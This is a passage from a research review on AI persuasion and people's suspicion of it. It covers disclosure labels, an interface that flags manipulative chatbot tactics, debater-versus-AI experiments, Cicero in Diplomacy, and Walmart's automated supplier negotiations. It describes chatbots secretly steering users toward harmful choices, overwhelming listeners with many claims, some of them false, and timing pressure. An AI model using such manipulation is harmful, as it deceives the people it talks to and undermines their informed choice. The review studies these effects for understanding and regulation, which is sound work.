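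A label should also reduce belief more when people have little except the source to go on. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, so learning that an AI made the picture removes most of the reason to believe it. A headline also gives hardly any support for its claim. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that such labels make people doubt even true headlines and headlines written by humans, because readers assume that the AI did all the work.

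A landowner can read a contract an AI drafted, or have a lawyer read it, whatever she thinks of the AI. Her opinion of the AI matters much more if it asks her to take its word that the cable will be quiet or that the company will repair her fence. The loan customers were in a similar position, with little more than a voice on the phone to judge by.

Studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. The same review lists an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, especially when the alternative was a human expert. But as Gallegos and colleagues point out, people's ratings of political messages don't necessarily match how much the messages change their minds. Ratings of how convincing an AI is may therefore reflect people's opinion of AI more than its influence on them.

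### Flagging tactics during the conversation

A notice at the start of a conversation can only describe the persuader in general terms. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*) instead tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics as the AI uses them. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for everyday advice while it secretly tried to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking risks with their savings.

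After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, small tags under its replies showed whether it was applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who clicked on a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted and read which tactic it used, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve. People without the notice and tags moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people who had them.

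The interface reduced trust in the chatbot more than it reduced the intention to follow its advice. On a seven-point scale, belief in the chatbot's good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5, a drop of 0.84 standard deviations. People's intention to act on at least some of the advice fell by 0.52 standard deviations. Smith and colleagues note that someone may recognise that an AI is manipulating them and still follow its advice. They didn't observe whether anyone acted on the advice later.

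Most people who received the warnings were not especially combative. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from these users and found that they showed no resistance in about 40% of messages, argued with the substance of the advice in 28%, and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. They asked for sources or proof in only 21 messages (1.1%). Even those requests were not strictly verification, because they were addressed to the chatbot under suspicion. The transcripts would not show whether anyone looked something up in another window.

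People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim. That doesn't show that resistance protected people, since those who are hard to persuade probably argue more anyway. Everyone had to send at least seven messages, so the study also can't show whether the warnings would have led people to leave. Outside the laboratory, the most common and safest response to the first warning might be to close the chat window.

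At the end of the study, all participants learned what the chatbot had been trying to do. Both groups then rated AI assistants in general as less competent and less honest than they had at the start, and were less comfortable acting on an assistant's advice without checking it. A bad experience with one AI may therefore make people check the next one more carefully, though participants answered the survey minutes after an unpleasant surprise, and their distrust may not last.

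The interface took its warnings straight from the chatbot's plan for each reply, which included a tactic and a hidden aim. A company using an AI to manipulate people wouldn't hand over such a plan. When two of the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately on which replies used which, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them.

### What EU law requires

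Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting their data. Its first paragraph requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't prescribe a design for the notice. The badge and banner in the experiment were one prominent way of complying.

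The rule requires the provider to tell users that the system is an AI, but not that it is being used to change their minds, which view it is promoting or what instructions it follows. A company could have complied by showing the label that didn't reduce the chatbot's influence and withholding the information that halved it. The rule may have more effect on phone calls, where people can't always tell that the caller is an AI.

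EU Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. Advertisers that use personal data to choose their audience must also explain the main criteria. The regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think its approach would be a better model for chatbot disclosure than a label that only identifies the technology.

They also see problems with requiring companies to disclose intent. People may stop noticing a warning they see every day, and disclosure would also weaken the influence of a health authority that uses a chatbot to give accurate information. A dishonest company could publish harmless instructions and run its chatbot on different ones. The researchers therefore want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. Since even trained readers struggle to identify manipulative tactics from a transcript,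 an auditor would probably need access to the chatbot's actual instructions.

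## AI persuaders that beat champion debaters, and who will talk to them

Unlike the disclosure experiments, the four experiments in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. They involved 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The AI beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. How much we can learn about suspicion from these results depends on whether participants knew they were talking to an AI, and whether people like them would have started the conversation without being paid.

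### The contest

In three of the experiments, participants rated a UK policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a 100-point scale. They then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for the policy, and rated it again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with a bot about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by giving information.

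The researchers gave the humans a good chance of winning. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters picked the policies they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised support by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did. The AI beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2 points. The canvassers' median experience was about 10,000 such conversations.

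Because a few people may be far more persuasive than average, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. In the experiments with debaters and online workers, none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. The highest, a debater's, was 4 points below it.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, the AI's estimated effect was 17.2 pence per person, nearly three times the canvassers' 6.4 pence. That ratio is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0 to 12.8 pence. The 10.8-pence difference is more certain, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence. The experiment only tested small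 donations from money that participants had just received.

### What participants knew about their partner

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They also did not ask participants to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, states that participants clearly knew they were debating an AI, but the paper's methods contradict this. The AI's win over the debaters therefore does not show how people respond to a persuader they know is an AI.

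Many participants may have worked out that their partner was an AI, however. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Participants rated the AI 7.5 points more human-like when the researchers made its replies shorter and slower. So people noticed a difference, but the ratings don't show how many concluded that they were talking to a machine.

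Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot that introduced itself as Claude, an AI assistant, with one that claimed to be Nicole, a human teacher in El Paso. In an experiment with 5,198 people, both chatbots argued that immigrants living in the US illegally should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. They were equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.00 on a five-point scale, while the chatbots' overall effect was 0.36. Given the margin of error, admitting to being an AI could have reduced or increased persuasion by up to just under a fifth of that effect.

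Participants may have realized that Nicole was an AI, because her greeting, as printed in the paper's appendix, begins with the words "AI Assistant". If they saw that label, the two versions differed less than the researchers intended. Still, the version that admitted to being an AI did not drive people away, though these participants, too, were paid to stay. The median participant wrote 104 words to it over five turns, compared with 92 words over four turns to Nicole, and 0.8% of its group failed to answer the final questions, compared with 2.3% of hers.

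The AI would therefore probably still persuade people more than the debaters did if it were labeled as an AI, at least on policy questions where people can judge the arguments for themselves. Disclosing its intent might reduce its effect more than the label would. If disclosure halved the effect, as it did for the campaign chatbot, the AI would move opinions by about 6.5 points, less than a debater whose intent was not disclosed.

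### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to make the debaters more persuasive. They invited them back and gave 43 of them a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. For eight hours the debaters could chat with the AI, reread their old conversations alongside scores for how far each had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But they were only 1.0 point more persuasive than before, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

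The researchers then limited the amount of text the AI could produce in a given time to what the debaters had managed. Its messages now averaged about 51 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. Its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI had been winning by supplying more facts. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by roughly half as much. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted persuasion. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference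 in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

That pattern doesn't prove that people were weighing the facts. Huxiu's commentator suggests that a long reply may look authoritative, or contain more points than anyone could answer. A listener who gives up under thirty arguments would move the slider in the same direction as one who finds them convincing. The chat software also slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in text or start typing before the other person had replied. At work, a salesperson with prepared answers might close part of the gap.

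The claims were not always true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg's team, checked 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, models moved opinions by nearly 11 points when instructed to use plenty of facts, and by about 8 when instructed simply to persuade. The models that gave more facts also got more of them wrong. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

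### A listener who insists on short replies

If Ruth, the customer with the electricity offer, is texting with the AI, she could tell it to send no more than two or three sentences at a time. In the handicap experiment, limits on the AI reduced how far it moved people from nearly 14 points to about 9.7. As a rough estimate, her rule would cancel the AI's advantage over a coached champion debater but leave about 70% of its effect.

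Cutting the claims from 37 to 12 reduced the AI's effect by about 4.2 points. In the experiments, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each halving should reduce the effect by about the same amount, 2.6 points. If Ruth allowed only six claims, the AI would still move her by about 7 points, by a rough estimate, which is about as much as a professional canvasser would. This extrapolates beyond the AI conversations the researchers observed, but it suggests that limiting how much an AI can say weakens its persuasion only gradually.

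Short replies can also lengthen the decision. If the handicapped AI made its 12 claims in six messages, it would need about 18 messages to make all 37. At 92 seconds each, Ruth would wait 28 minutes instead of 9, plus the time she takes to read and answer. The experiment capped conversations at ten turns, so the AI could not continue that long. Outside the experiment, a slow conversation protects Ruth only if she ends it before the AI has said everything it would have said at full speed.

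Hackenburg and colleagues limited length and speed together, so they can't tell which mattered more. If facts persuaded people, length probably mattered more, so Ruth gains little by making the AI wait between long messages unless she uses the time to think or check. Limiting the AI also means she learns less, since the limit applies to true claims as well as false ones. And participants did not choose the limit. Someone who demands short replies is probably already wary, and may be harder to persuade at any length.

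If she decides to check what she hears, the number of claims the AI makes becomes a problem for both of them. At two minutes per claim, checking 12 claims takes 24 minutes and checking 37 takes 74 minutes. An AI that piles up facts will persuade a trusting listener sooner, but a careful listener will spend longer checking them. The AI might do better with the careful listener by offering three claims that are easy to confirm. The debating experiments never rewarded that approach, because nobody had to sign anything and participants had little reason to check.

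### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The humans' effects had also faded substantially. The people from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than the rest. The researchers had not planned this follow-up when they registered the experiments.

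Human persuasion faded too, so the decay doesn't necessarily mean that people had become suspicious of what the AI told them. They may have forgotten the arguments or since heard the other side. The decay may not matter when an AI needs only one signature, because the belief has to last only until the person signs. It matters more when consent comes in stages. A landowner who agrees in principle in March may have returned to her old view by the time the lawyers send the contract in December.

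This gives a persuader reason to hurry and a listener reason to wait, but the wait has to be long. When Chen and colleagues questioned their participants again after five weeks, a little over half of the chatbot's effect remained. If the decline was steady, a week's delay would remove only about a tenth of the effect. Waiting overnight to decide will therefore do little for Ruth if she only lets time pass. The much shorter pauses in the forewarning experiments presumably helped because people used them to prepare objections.

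### Whether people learn to be suspicious

People can learn from being misled only if they find out. In the revised version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report almost no link between a persuader's false claims and participants' sense of being lied to. The correlation was 0.05, which means that differences in false claims accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how deceived people felt.

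So participants who had just heard a series of false claims felt hardly more deceived than those who had heard the truth. They had little basis for vigilance, because most of the claims were about matters such as welfare spending or the war in Ukraine, which few people could check from memory. Suspicion based on the content of a message may therefore fail just when the message is false, leaving people to rely on what they think of its source.

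Most participants in these experiments had several conversations, each about a different policy within an experiment. The AI's advantage held up when the researchers took this into account. But nobody told participants afterwards which claims were false or which partners had been machines, so they could hardly have learned much from the experience. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest studying repeated conversations in future research, because further talks might sustain the effect or add to it.

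People should find it easier to learn not to rely on an assistant that is consistently wrong, provided its errors come to light. Someone whose assistant keeps giving her the wrong train times will stop relying on it within days, because she keeps missing trains. But a company can't test a claim that a buried cable will be silent until it has dug the trench, and a claim about what a policy would do may never be tested. Experience should make people warier of AI in areas where they soon see the results, but may leave them as trusting as before in areas where they don't. If the AI proves right wherever people can check, they may also come to trust it on claims they can't check.

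General knowledge of how AI works might protect people even if they haven't had a bad experience with it. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes research by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington, which suggests that people who know more about AI models are less susceptible to their influence. Fisher thinks that knowing a bot makes mistakes may protect them. People who understand AI also differ from others in education and interests, which may partly explain the result.

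In the 2019 loan calls, by contrast, customers who had used AI before were less put off when the bot disclosed that it was a bot. Both findings can be right, because the loan customers were deciding whether to listen at all, while Fisher studied how far people are swayed once they do. Familiarity may make people more willing to talk to an AI but slower to believe it. If so, there would be fewer quick refusals and more long conversations, perhaps with people checking the AI's claims at the end.

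People become warier when someone shows them how an AI misled them, as happened at the end of the experiment that flagged manipulative tactics. Persuaders outside experiments rarely explain how they misled people, but a scandal in the news might make many people warier at once, including those who had never spoken to the AI involved.

### Getting people to start talking

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and was paid for it. Chen and colleagues point out that outside a study, a person must receive a message before deciding whether to accept it, as the political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992. The share of a population that an AI persuades is then the share that receives its message multiplied by the share of recipients who accept it. Laboratory studies measure only acceptance, because the researchers make sure that everyone receives the message.

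To measure the first step, Chen and colleagues advertised on the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook. In March 2025, 8,253 users saw one of the advertisements, and 248 of them, or 3%, took the survey that contained the chatbot. Of those, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. Press reports, including Huxiu's article, have since used these results to say that of 8,000 people offered a dollar to talk politics with an AI, only 73 did so.

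The 73 are therefore the people who kept a conversation going. More than three times as many had accepted the invitation, but 59% of those who accepted never replied after the chatbot introduced itself as an AI assistant and asked for their thoughts on college fees for undocumented immigrants. Many had evidently come for the $1 payment, since at least 66 people gave an email address to collect it without typing anything to the chatbot.

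An earlier advertisement, which offered no money, reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks, but to only 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything. The advertisement had already invited people to talk to a chatbot, so discovering that it was an AI can hardly explain why most who clicked wrote nothing. The effort of typing out a political opinion for a stranger, human or not, seems at least as likely a reason.

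These rates greatly limit what better arguments can achieve. Chen and colleagues assume that a conversation wins lasting support from about 5% of people, or roughly four of the 73. An AI twice as persuasive would win over about seven. Even an AI that convinced everyone who wrote to it twice would have persuaded fewer than 1% of those who saw the advertisement. Greater skill helps more if it also produces better advertisements and opening lines, but the study did not test this.

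Chen and colleagues nevertheless estimated that chatbots were cheaper than conventional campaigning, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter against about $100 for video advertisements. Their assumptions favored the chatbot, as they partly acknowledge. They assumed that it would be as persuasive in a real campaign as in their survey. For the video, they asked 12 experts how much of its effect in the survey would persist in a real campaign, and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer was 14%. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

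### Suspicion or lack of interest

The Meta advertisements can't show how much suspicion of AI contributed to the poor response, because Chen and colleagues ran no matching advertisement for a chat with a human. Most people scroll past most advertisements, so an invitation to discuss college fees with a human volunteer might also have drawn only 73 people out of 8,253. If it had drawn 700, the use of AI would be the obvious explanation for the difference.

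A better test would send similar users otherwise identical invitations, randomly varying whether the partner is a person or an AI and whether the topic is politics or something harmless, such as holiday plans. If people distrust AI in general, they should avoid it on both topics. If politics bores or annoys them, they should decline to discuss it with either partner but accept either for holiday plans. If they specifically dislike being persuaded by a machine, acceptance should be lowest for invitations to discuss politics with an AI.

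When people stop responding also helps distinguish suspicion from boredom. The loan customers who hung up had answered the phone and listened until the bot said it was a bot, so the disclosure itself made them hang up. The silent visitors to Chen and colleagues' chatbot knew it was an AI before they arrived. Their silence looks more like lack of interest, though someone can click on a link out of curiosity and become wary when the chatbot asks for her opinion on immigration.

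When an AI needs one landowner's consent, an unanswered letter causes the same delay whatever the reason, but the reason affects what the AI can do next. It can win over an uninterested landowner by offering more money or getting to the point sooner, but a suspicious one may take a more generous offer as proof of a catch. Some people can't ignore the message. A planning officer has to read an application that meets the rules, even if she dislikes its author, so any suspicion has to show up later, in how closely she examines it.

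### Whether AI persuades anyone outside studies

Companies were already using AI to persuade customers by November 2026, so a post on the online forum LessWrong that month was wrong, taken literally, to claim that AI persuasion is absent outside studies. The Chinese lender's AI had for years been persuading borrowers to pay, and Javo was selling cosmetics and hotel rooms that summer. Researchers or vendors measured these cases, but the customers were real and the companies were trying to make money.

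The claim is harder to dismiss for politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite several reports of AI in use, including a July 2026 story by the US broadcaster NPR about AI and political text messages, and a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election that a company called Convos published on its own website. These reports suggest that people are trying to persuade voters with AI. They are much weaker evidence that the attempts change many minds, and Convos has an incentive to make its own campaign look successful.

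A more defensible claim is that the large effects seen in experiments have yet to show up in ordinary life. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted by Smithsonian magazine, also expects that getting people to engage with such chatbots outside experiments will be very hard. Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of this, since few campaigns can count on 14 minutes of a voter's attention without paying for it.

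The weak point in this argument is that people already choose to talk to AI systems. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for the leading chatbots in March 2025. Someone who consults an assistant about a holiday or a tax form is already paying attention to it. Huxiu describes an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68% of people chose that book. If the books were equally appealing and the recommendation had no effect, we would expect an even split.

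This kind of persuasion also avoids most of the defences that people use against a cold caller. The user has started the conversation herself, trusts the assistant enough to ask, and sees no salesman to be wary of. But an AI trying to get a landowner's signature would usually be a stranger writing on behalf of a developer, and the landowner might well ask her own assistant about the letter.

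## Negotiating and cooperating with a known machine

A landowner who gets a letter from a developer's AI can sign or refuse, but she can also ask for more money or a different route for the cable. In the sales and debt-collection calls, the AI made nearly all the requests, but in a negotiation each side has something the other wants, so people have a reason to keep dealing with a machine they distrust. The evidence suggests that they usually do, though they cooperate with it less or give it worse terms. The few experiments that measured time found little sign that people decided more slowly when they knew they were dealing with a machine.

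### A game of trust against a bot

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each player gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

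Repeating the game changes the calculation, because players can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose a partner cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for good. Over 50 rounds with this partner, a player who always cooperates earns 150 points, and one who always defects earns 54. But cooperating only makes sense if a player expects the partner to cooperate too, so the game partly tests trust.

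In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues report an experiment from the winter of 2017–18 in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a game, about half with another person and half with a bot. Within each half, the researchers told some people the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite. This let them separate the effect of how well the bot played from the effect of what people believed about it. The bot was an algorithm that learned which moves to make, and is much older than today's AI negotiators.

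When people thought the bot was human, they cooperated with it more than with real humans. Cooperation between humans declined over the 50 rounds, but the bot kept its partners' cooperation steady by rewarding cooperation, forgiving some lapses and punishing long spells of defection. Telling people that their partner was a bot reduced their cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which cancelled the bot's advantage. The disclosed bot did as well as a human only late in the game, after cooperation between humans had declined.

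In the first round, people were about as likely to cooperate with a supposed bot as with a supposed human. In the second and third rounds, they were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had made the same moves, whatever those moves were.

The gap did not close over fifty rounds of play, or when another 190 players were told that people do better if they treat the bot like a human. The bot's algorithm may have helped to keep the gap open. It aimed for a target payoff that began at three points, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell as people defected. A lower target made the bot less likely to try to establish cooperation, and the target fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. The experiment therefore can't show whether a consistently cooperative bot would have won over distrustful players.

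Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues left the speed of interaction to future research. Jiang and colleagues measured it in an experiment in which 30 people each played three sets of 50 rounds against GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2024. The researchers described the opponent as a human in one set, a rule-based program in another and a language model in the third. Participants cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed human and in about 48% with each supposed machine.

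Participants also decided faster against the machines. The average decision time was 454 for the supposed human, 399 for the language model and 374 for the rule-based program. The paper gives no unit, but if these are seconds per set, people spent about nine seconds on each move against the supposed human and about eight against a machine. Perhaps they thought harder about what a human might be planning, or cared less about how a machine would react. The study had few participants, all aged 18 to 29, and almost all of them used language models at least weekly, so warier people might behave differently.

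### Cicero at the negotiating table

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players represent European powers on the eve of the First World War. They make deals in conversation and then submit their moves, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI that combined a language model with a system for planning moves. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

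Meta asked Cicero's opponents only afterwards whether they thought any player had been a computer. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues told players beforehand that a bot would take part, but not which players it controlled. They ran 24 games, each with two to four humans and Cicero playing the remaining powers.

Cicero won 20 of the games but was a poor persuader. The researchers asked players to enter their planned moves before each round of talks, and counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player then made a suggested move that was not in that player's plan. Humans persuaded other humans in 21.1% of their attempts, while Cicero persuaded humans in 10.9% of its attempts.

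Players also suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of the messages they received from it as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans. But Cicero seems to have broken commitments less often. An automated check found broken commitments in 0.76% of its messages to humans, compared with 1.5% of humans' messages to each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the flagged cases were real. Players were also poor at spotting human lies, catching only five of the 45 that other humans admitted to telling them.

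Players lied more to Cicero than to each other. About 5.3% of the messages they sent to Cicero were lies, compared with 2.0% of those they sent to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues report the lies as shares of all the messages humans sent (3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to humans), which overstates the difference because humans sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. The researchers attribute the extra lying to players thinking Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. Borrowers in the debt-collection study also broke more of their promises to an AI, perhaps for a similar reason.

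Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that players could reliably identify Cicero. They used an F-score, which combines the share of bots a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. But about four of each player's six opponents were Cicero. If the researchers calculated the score in the usual way, a player who called every opponent a bot would have scored about 0.8. Players may have become more willing to suspect everyone without getting much better at telling bots from humans.

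The study doesn't show how much of Cicero's weak persuasion was due to suspicion. The researchers ran no games in which players were unaware of the bot, and Cicero also wrote more about moves and less about building alliances than humans did. Newer AI systems, including those that beat champion debaters in 2026, would probably argue better than Cicero. The games also don't show whether suspicion slows decisions, since every turn had a ten-minute limit.

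Cicero could win without persuading many people because it planned its moves so well. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, a copy using the best form of communication won only about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than one sending random messages. Playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 centres. A property developer's AI can't substitute good planning for persuasion if the law requires a landowner's signature.

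### Walmart's automated negotiations

Companies have used AI to negotiate real contracts for several years. Fortune (2021) described Pactum, whose chatbot negotiates contracts for large corporations, including Walmart. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) explains why Walmart wanted it. About a fifth of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms that were often not open to negotiation. Hiring enough buyers to negotiate with these smaller suppliers would have cost more than it gained.

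In a pilot, Walmart's buyers chose the suppliers and wrote the scenarios for a chatbot. The chatbot then led each supplier through a structured script, for example offering sales growth in exchange for lower prices. Suppliers knew they were dealing with software and could answer when it suited them. The pilot covered goods and services Walmart used itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services, according to ProcureCon, a conference for purchasing managers.

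Walmart invited about 100 suppliers to negotiate with a chatbot, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached an agreement with 64% of those, or about 57 companies, far above the target of 20%. ProcureCon instead applies the 64% to all 100 invited suppliers, which would mean 64 agreements. The negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got more time to pay.

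It's hard to say whether 11 days was fast. Many such suppliers had previously signed standard terms without negotiating, so there may have been no earlier negotiation to compare it with. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that the chatbot closed deals in "days rather than weeks". But in BrainStation's *Walmart Automates Supplier Negotiations with AI Platform Pactum*, Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand said that the process it replaced "used to take days". Suppliers also chose when to reply and probably spent some of the 11 days on other work, so the figure is a poor measure of how long anyone spent thinking about the offer or checking it.

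Most suppliers reportedly preferred the chatbot to a human. Fox Business puts the share at about 75%, while Pactum claims 82% for a Walmart campaign on payment terms. Pactum later claimed that Walmart negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and saved 3% on average. These figures need some caution because Pactum sells the software, and a small supplier may be reluctant to criticise a process that its largest customer has just introduced.

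### Why suspicion may have mattered less

The suppliers, like a landowner reading a contract drafted by an AI, could judge the written terms without trusting the chatbot, and Walmart had to pay. Players in the prisoner's dilemma and Diplomacy had no contract, so they had to rely on what their partner would do next. Clear terms are also easy to check, which makes it less risky to listen to a persuasive AI.

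The stakes were probably small too. On a $20,000 contract, a 1.5% price cut costs the supplier $300, which may be less than a lawyer would charge to look for a catch. But if the landowner gives a developer a permanent right to run a cable across her land, a badly worded clause could lower the land's value for decades. She has good reason to pay a lawyer and wait for the answer, even if she likes the price.

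Suppliers could also say no, and about 32 of the 89 that took part ended without a deal. People who feel free to refuse have less cause for reactance and don't need to hang up to protect themselves. But a company that sells most of its shopping carts to Walmart may not feel very free to refuse. Some suppliers may have agreed because Walmart was an important customer rather than because they were comfortable with the chatbot, and the pilot's results don't show which.

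Suppliers may also direct their suspicion at the company behind the software. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that suppliers trying to win new business often suspect a buyer is using automated negotiations only to push down its current supplier's prices, and fear they have no real chance of getting the contract. A human buyer could use their bids in the same way, so disclosing that the negotiator is an AI doesn't cause this suspicion, and a better-spoken AI would do little to remove it.

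Buyers don't always let the software make the final decision. According to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics centre, Walmart lets an AI settle replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, but at the shipping company Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement, which adds a verification step.

### The price of an AI label

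The Walmart pilot had no comparison group that thought it was dealing with a human. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) includes one, though in a game with small sums of money. The researchers put 2,234 people in groups of three to divide 12 points over ten rounds. Any two players could settle a round by holding the same division on screen for ten seconds, and a player who didn't join the agreement got nothing. Everyone was human, but the researchers presented some players to the others as AI. Only 9% of participants later said they had doubted the label.

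In groups that contained both labels, "AI" players earned 72.5 pence a round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence "human" players earned. "AI" players were in the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for "human" players, but about 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. They earned less even when all three players agreed, and the earnings gap showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds.

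The time players took to reach agreement can also be estimated from the value of each point, which started at 25.5 pence in each round and fell steadily to zero over two minutes. On average, points were still worth 20.9 pence when "human" players reached agreement and 20.7 pence when "AI" players did, so agreement took about 22 and 23 seconds respectively, including the ten-second hold. The comparison is weak because players with different labels were often in the same agreement and so finished at the same moment.

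Comparing whole groups gives a better estimate. Players earned 80.5 pence a round in groups labelled entirely human and 76.8 pence in groups labelled entirely AI. If slower agreement caused that whole difference, the "AI" groups took only four or five seconds longer to agree. Provisional agreements between two "AI" players also broke up more often, 18.0% of the time compared with 13.4% between two "human" players. But the label hardly ever prevented a deal, since only 60 of nearly 22,000 individual results came from rounds that ended without one.

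The label affected players' offers even though the terms were clear. The screen showed exactly what each person would get, and the software enforced the agreement, so nobody had to trust the "AI" to honor it. When "human" players had one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering the "AI" 2.4 points and the "human" 3.3. They could have done this without fearing manipulation. Godazgar and colleagues suggest that people may have expected an AI to bargain differently, or applied a different standard of fairness to it.

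Some groups learned that the AI players were acting on behalf of humans, as a developer's AI would be. The gap was 14.8 pence a round in those groups and 16.0 pence in groups where the AI supposedly acted for itself. The researchers couldn't quite rule out a meaningful difference between the two, but a landowner who is told that the AI represents real people may not treat it much better.

Good behaviour might help more. Godazgar and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents built on language models overcame the usual penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. They also cite *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), in which players' choice of partner changed with experience. These results suggest that the lasting prejudice against the 2017 bot is not inevitable. But a landowner who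 sells one right of way won't have dozens of rounds to learn that the developer's AI is fair.

If she treated the AI as these players did, the developer might have to offer her more money than if a human were negotiating, but wouldn't necessarily wait longer for an answer. It's risky to apply that result to her, though, because the players had a two-minute clock and lost money with every second they spent thinking. She may lose nothing by waiting, and if hers is the only possible route for the cable, she may expect the offer to rise.

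## A Reddit forum and an air-quality regulator that found AI advocacy afterwards

The suppliers who bargained with Walmart's chatbot knew from the start that it was software and could consider that before agreeing to anything. When an AI's role is hidden, people may become suspicious only after they have changed their minds or voted. This happened on a Reddit forum where researchers secretly posted AI-written arguments. Something similar happened at a Californian air-quality regulator, which received more than 20,000 emails through a campaign platform that sells AI tools. Both exposures led to promises of new checks, but there is little sign that these have slowed any later decision.

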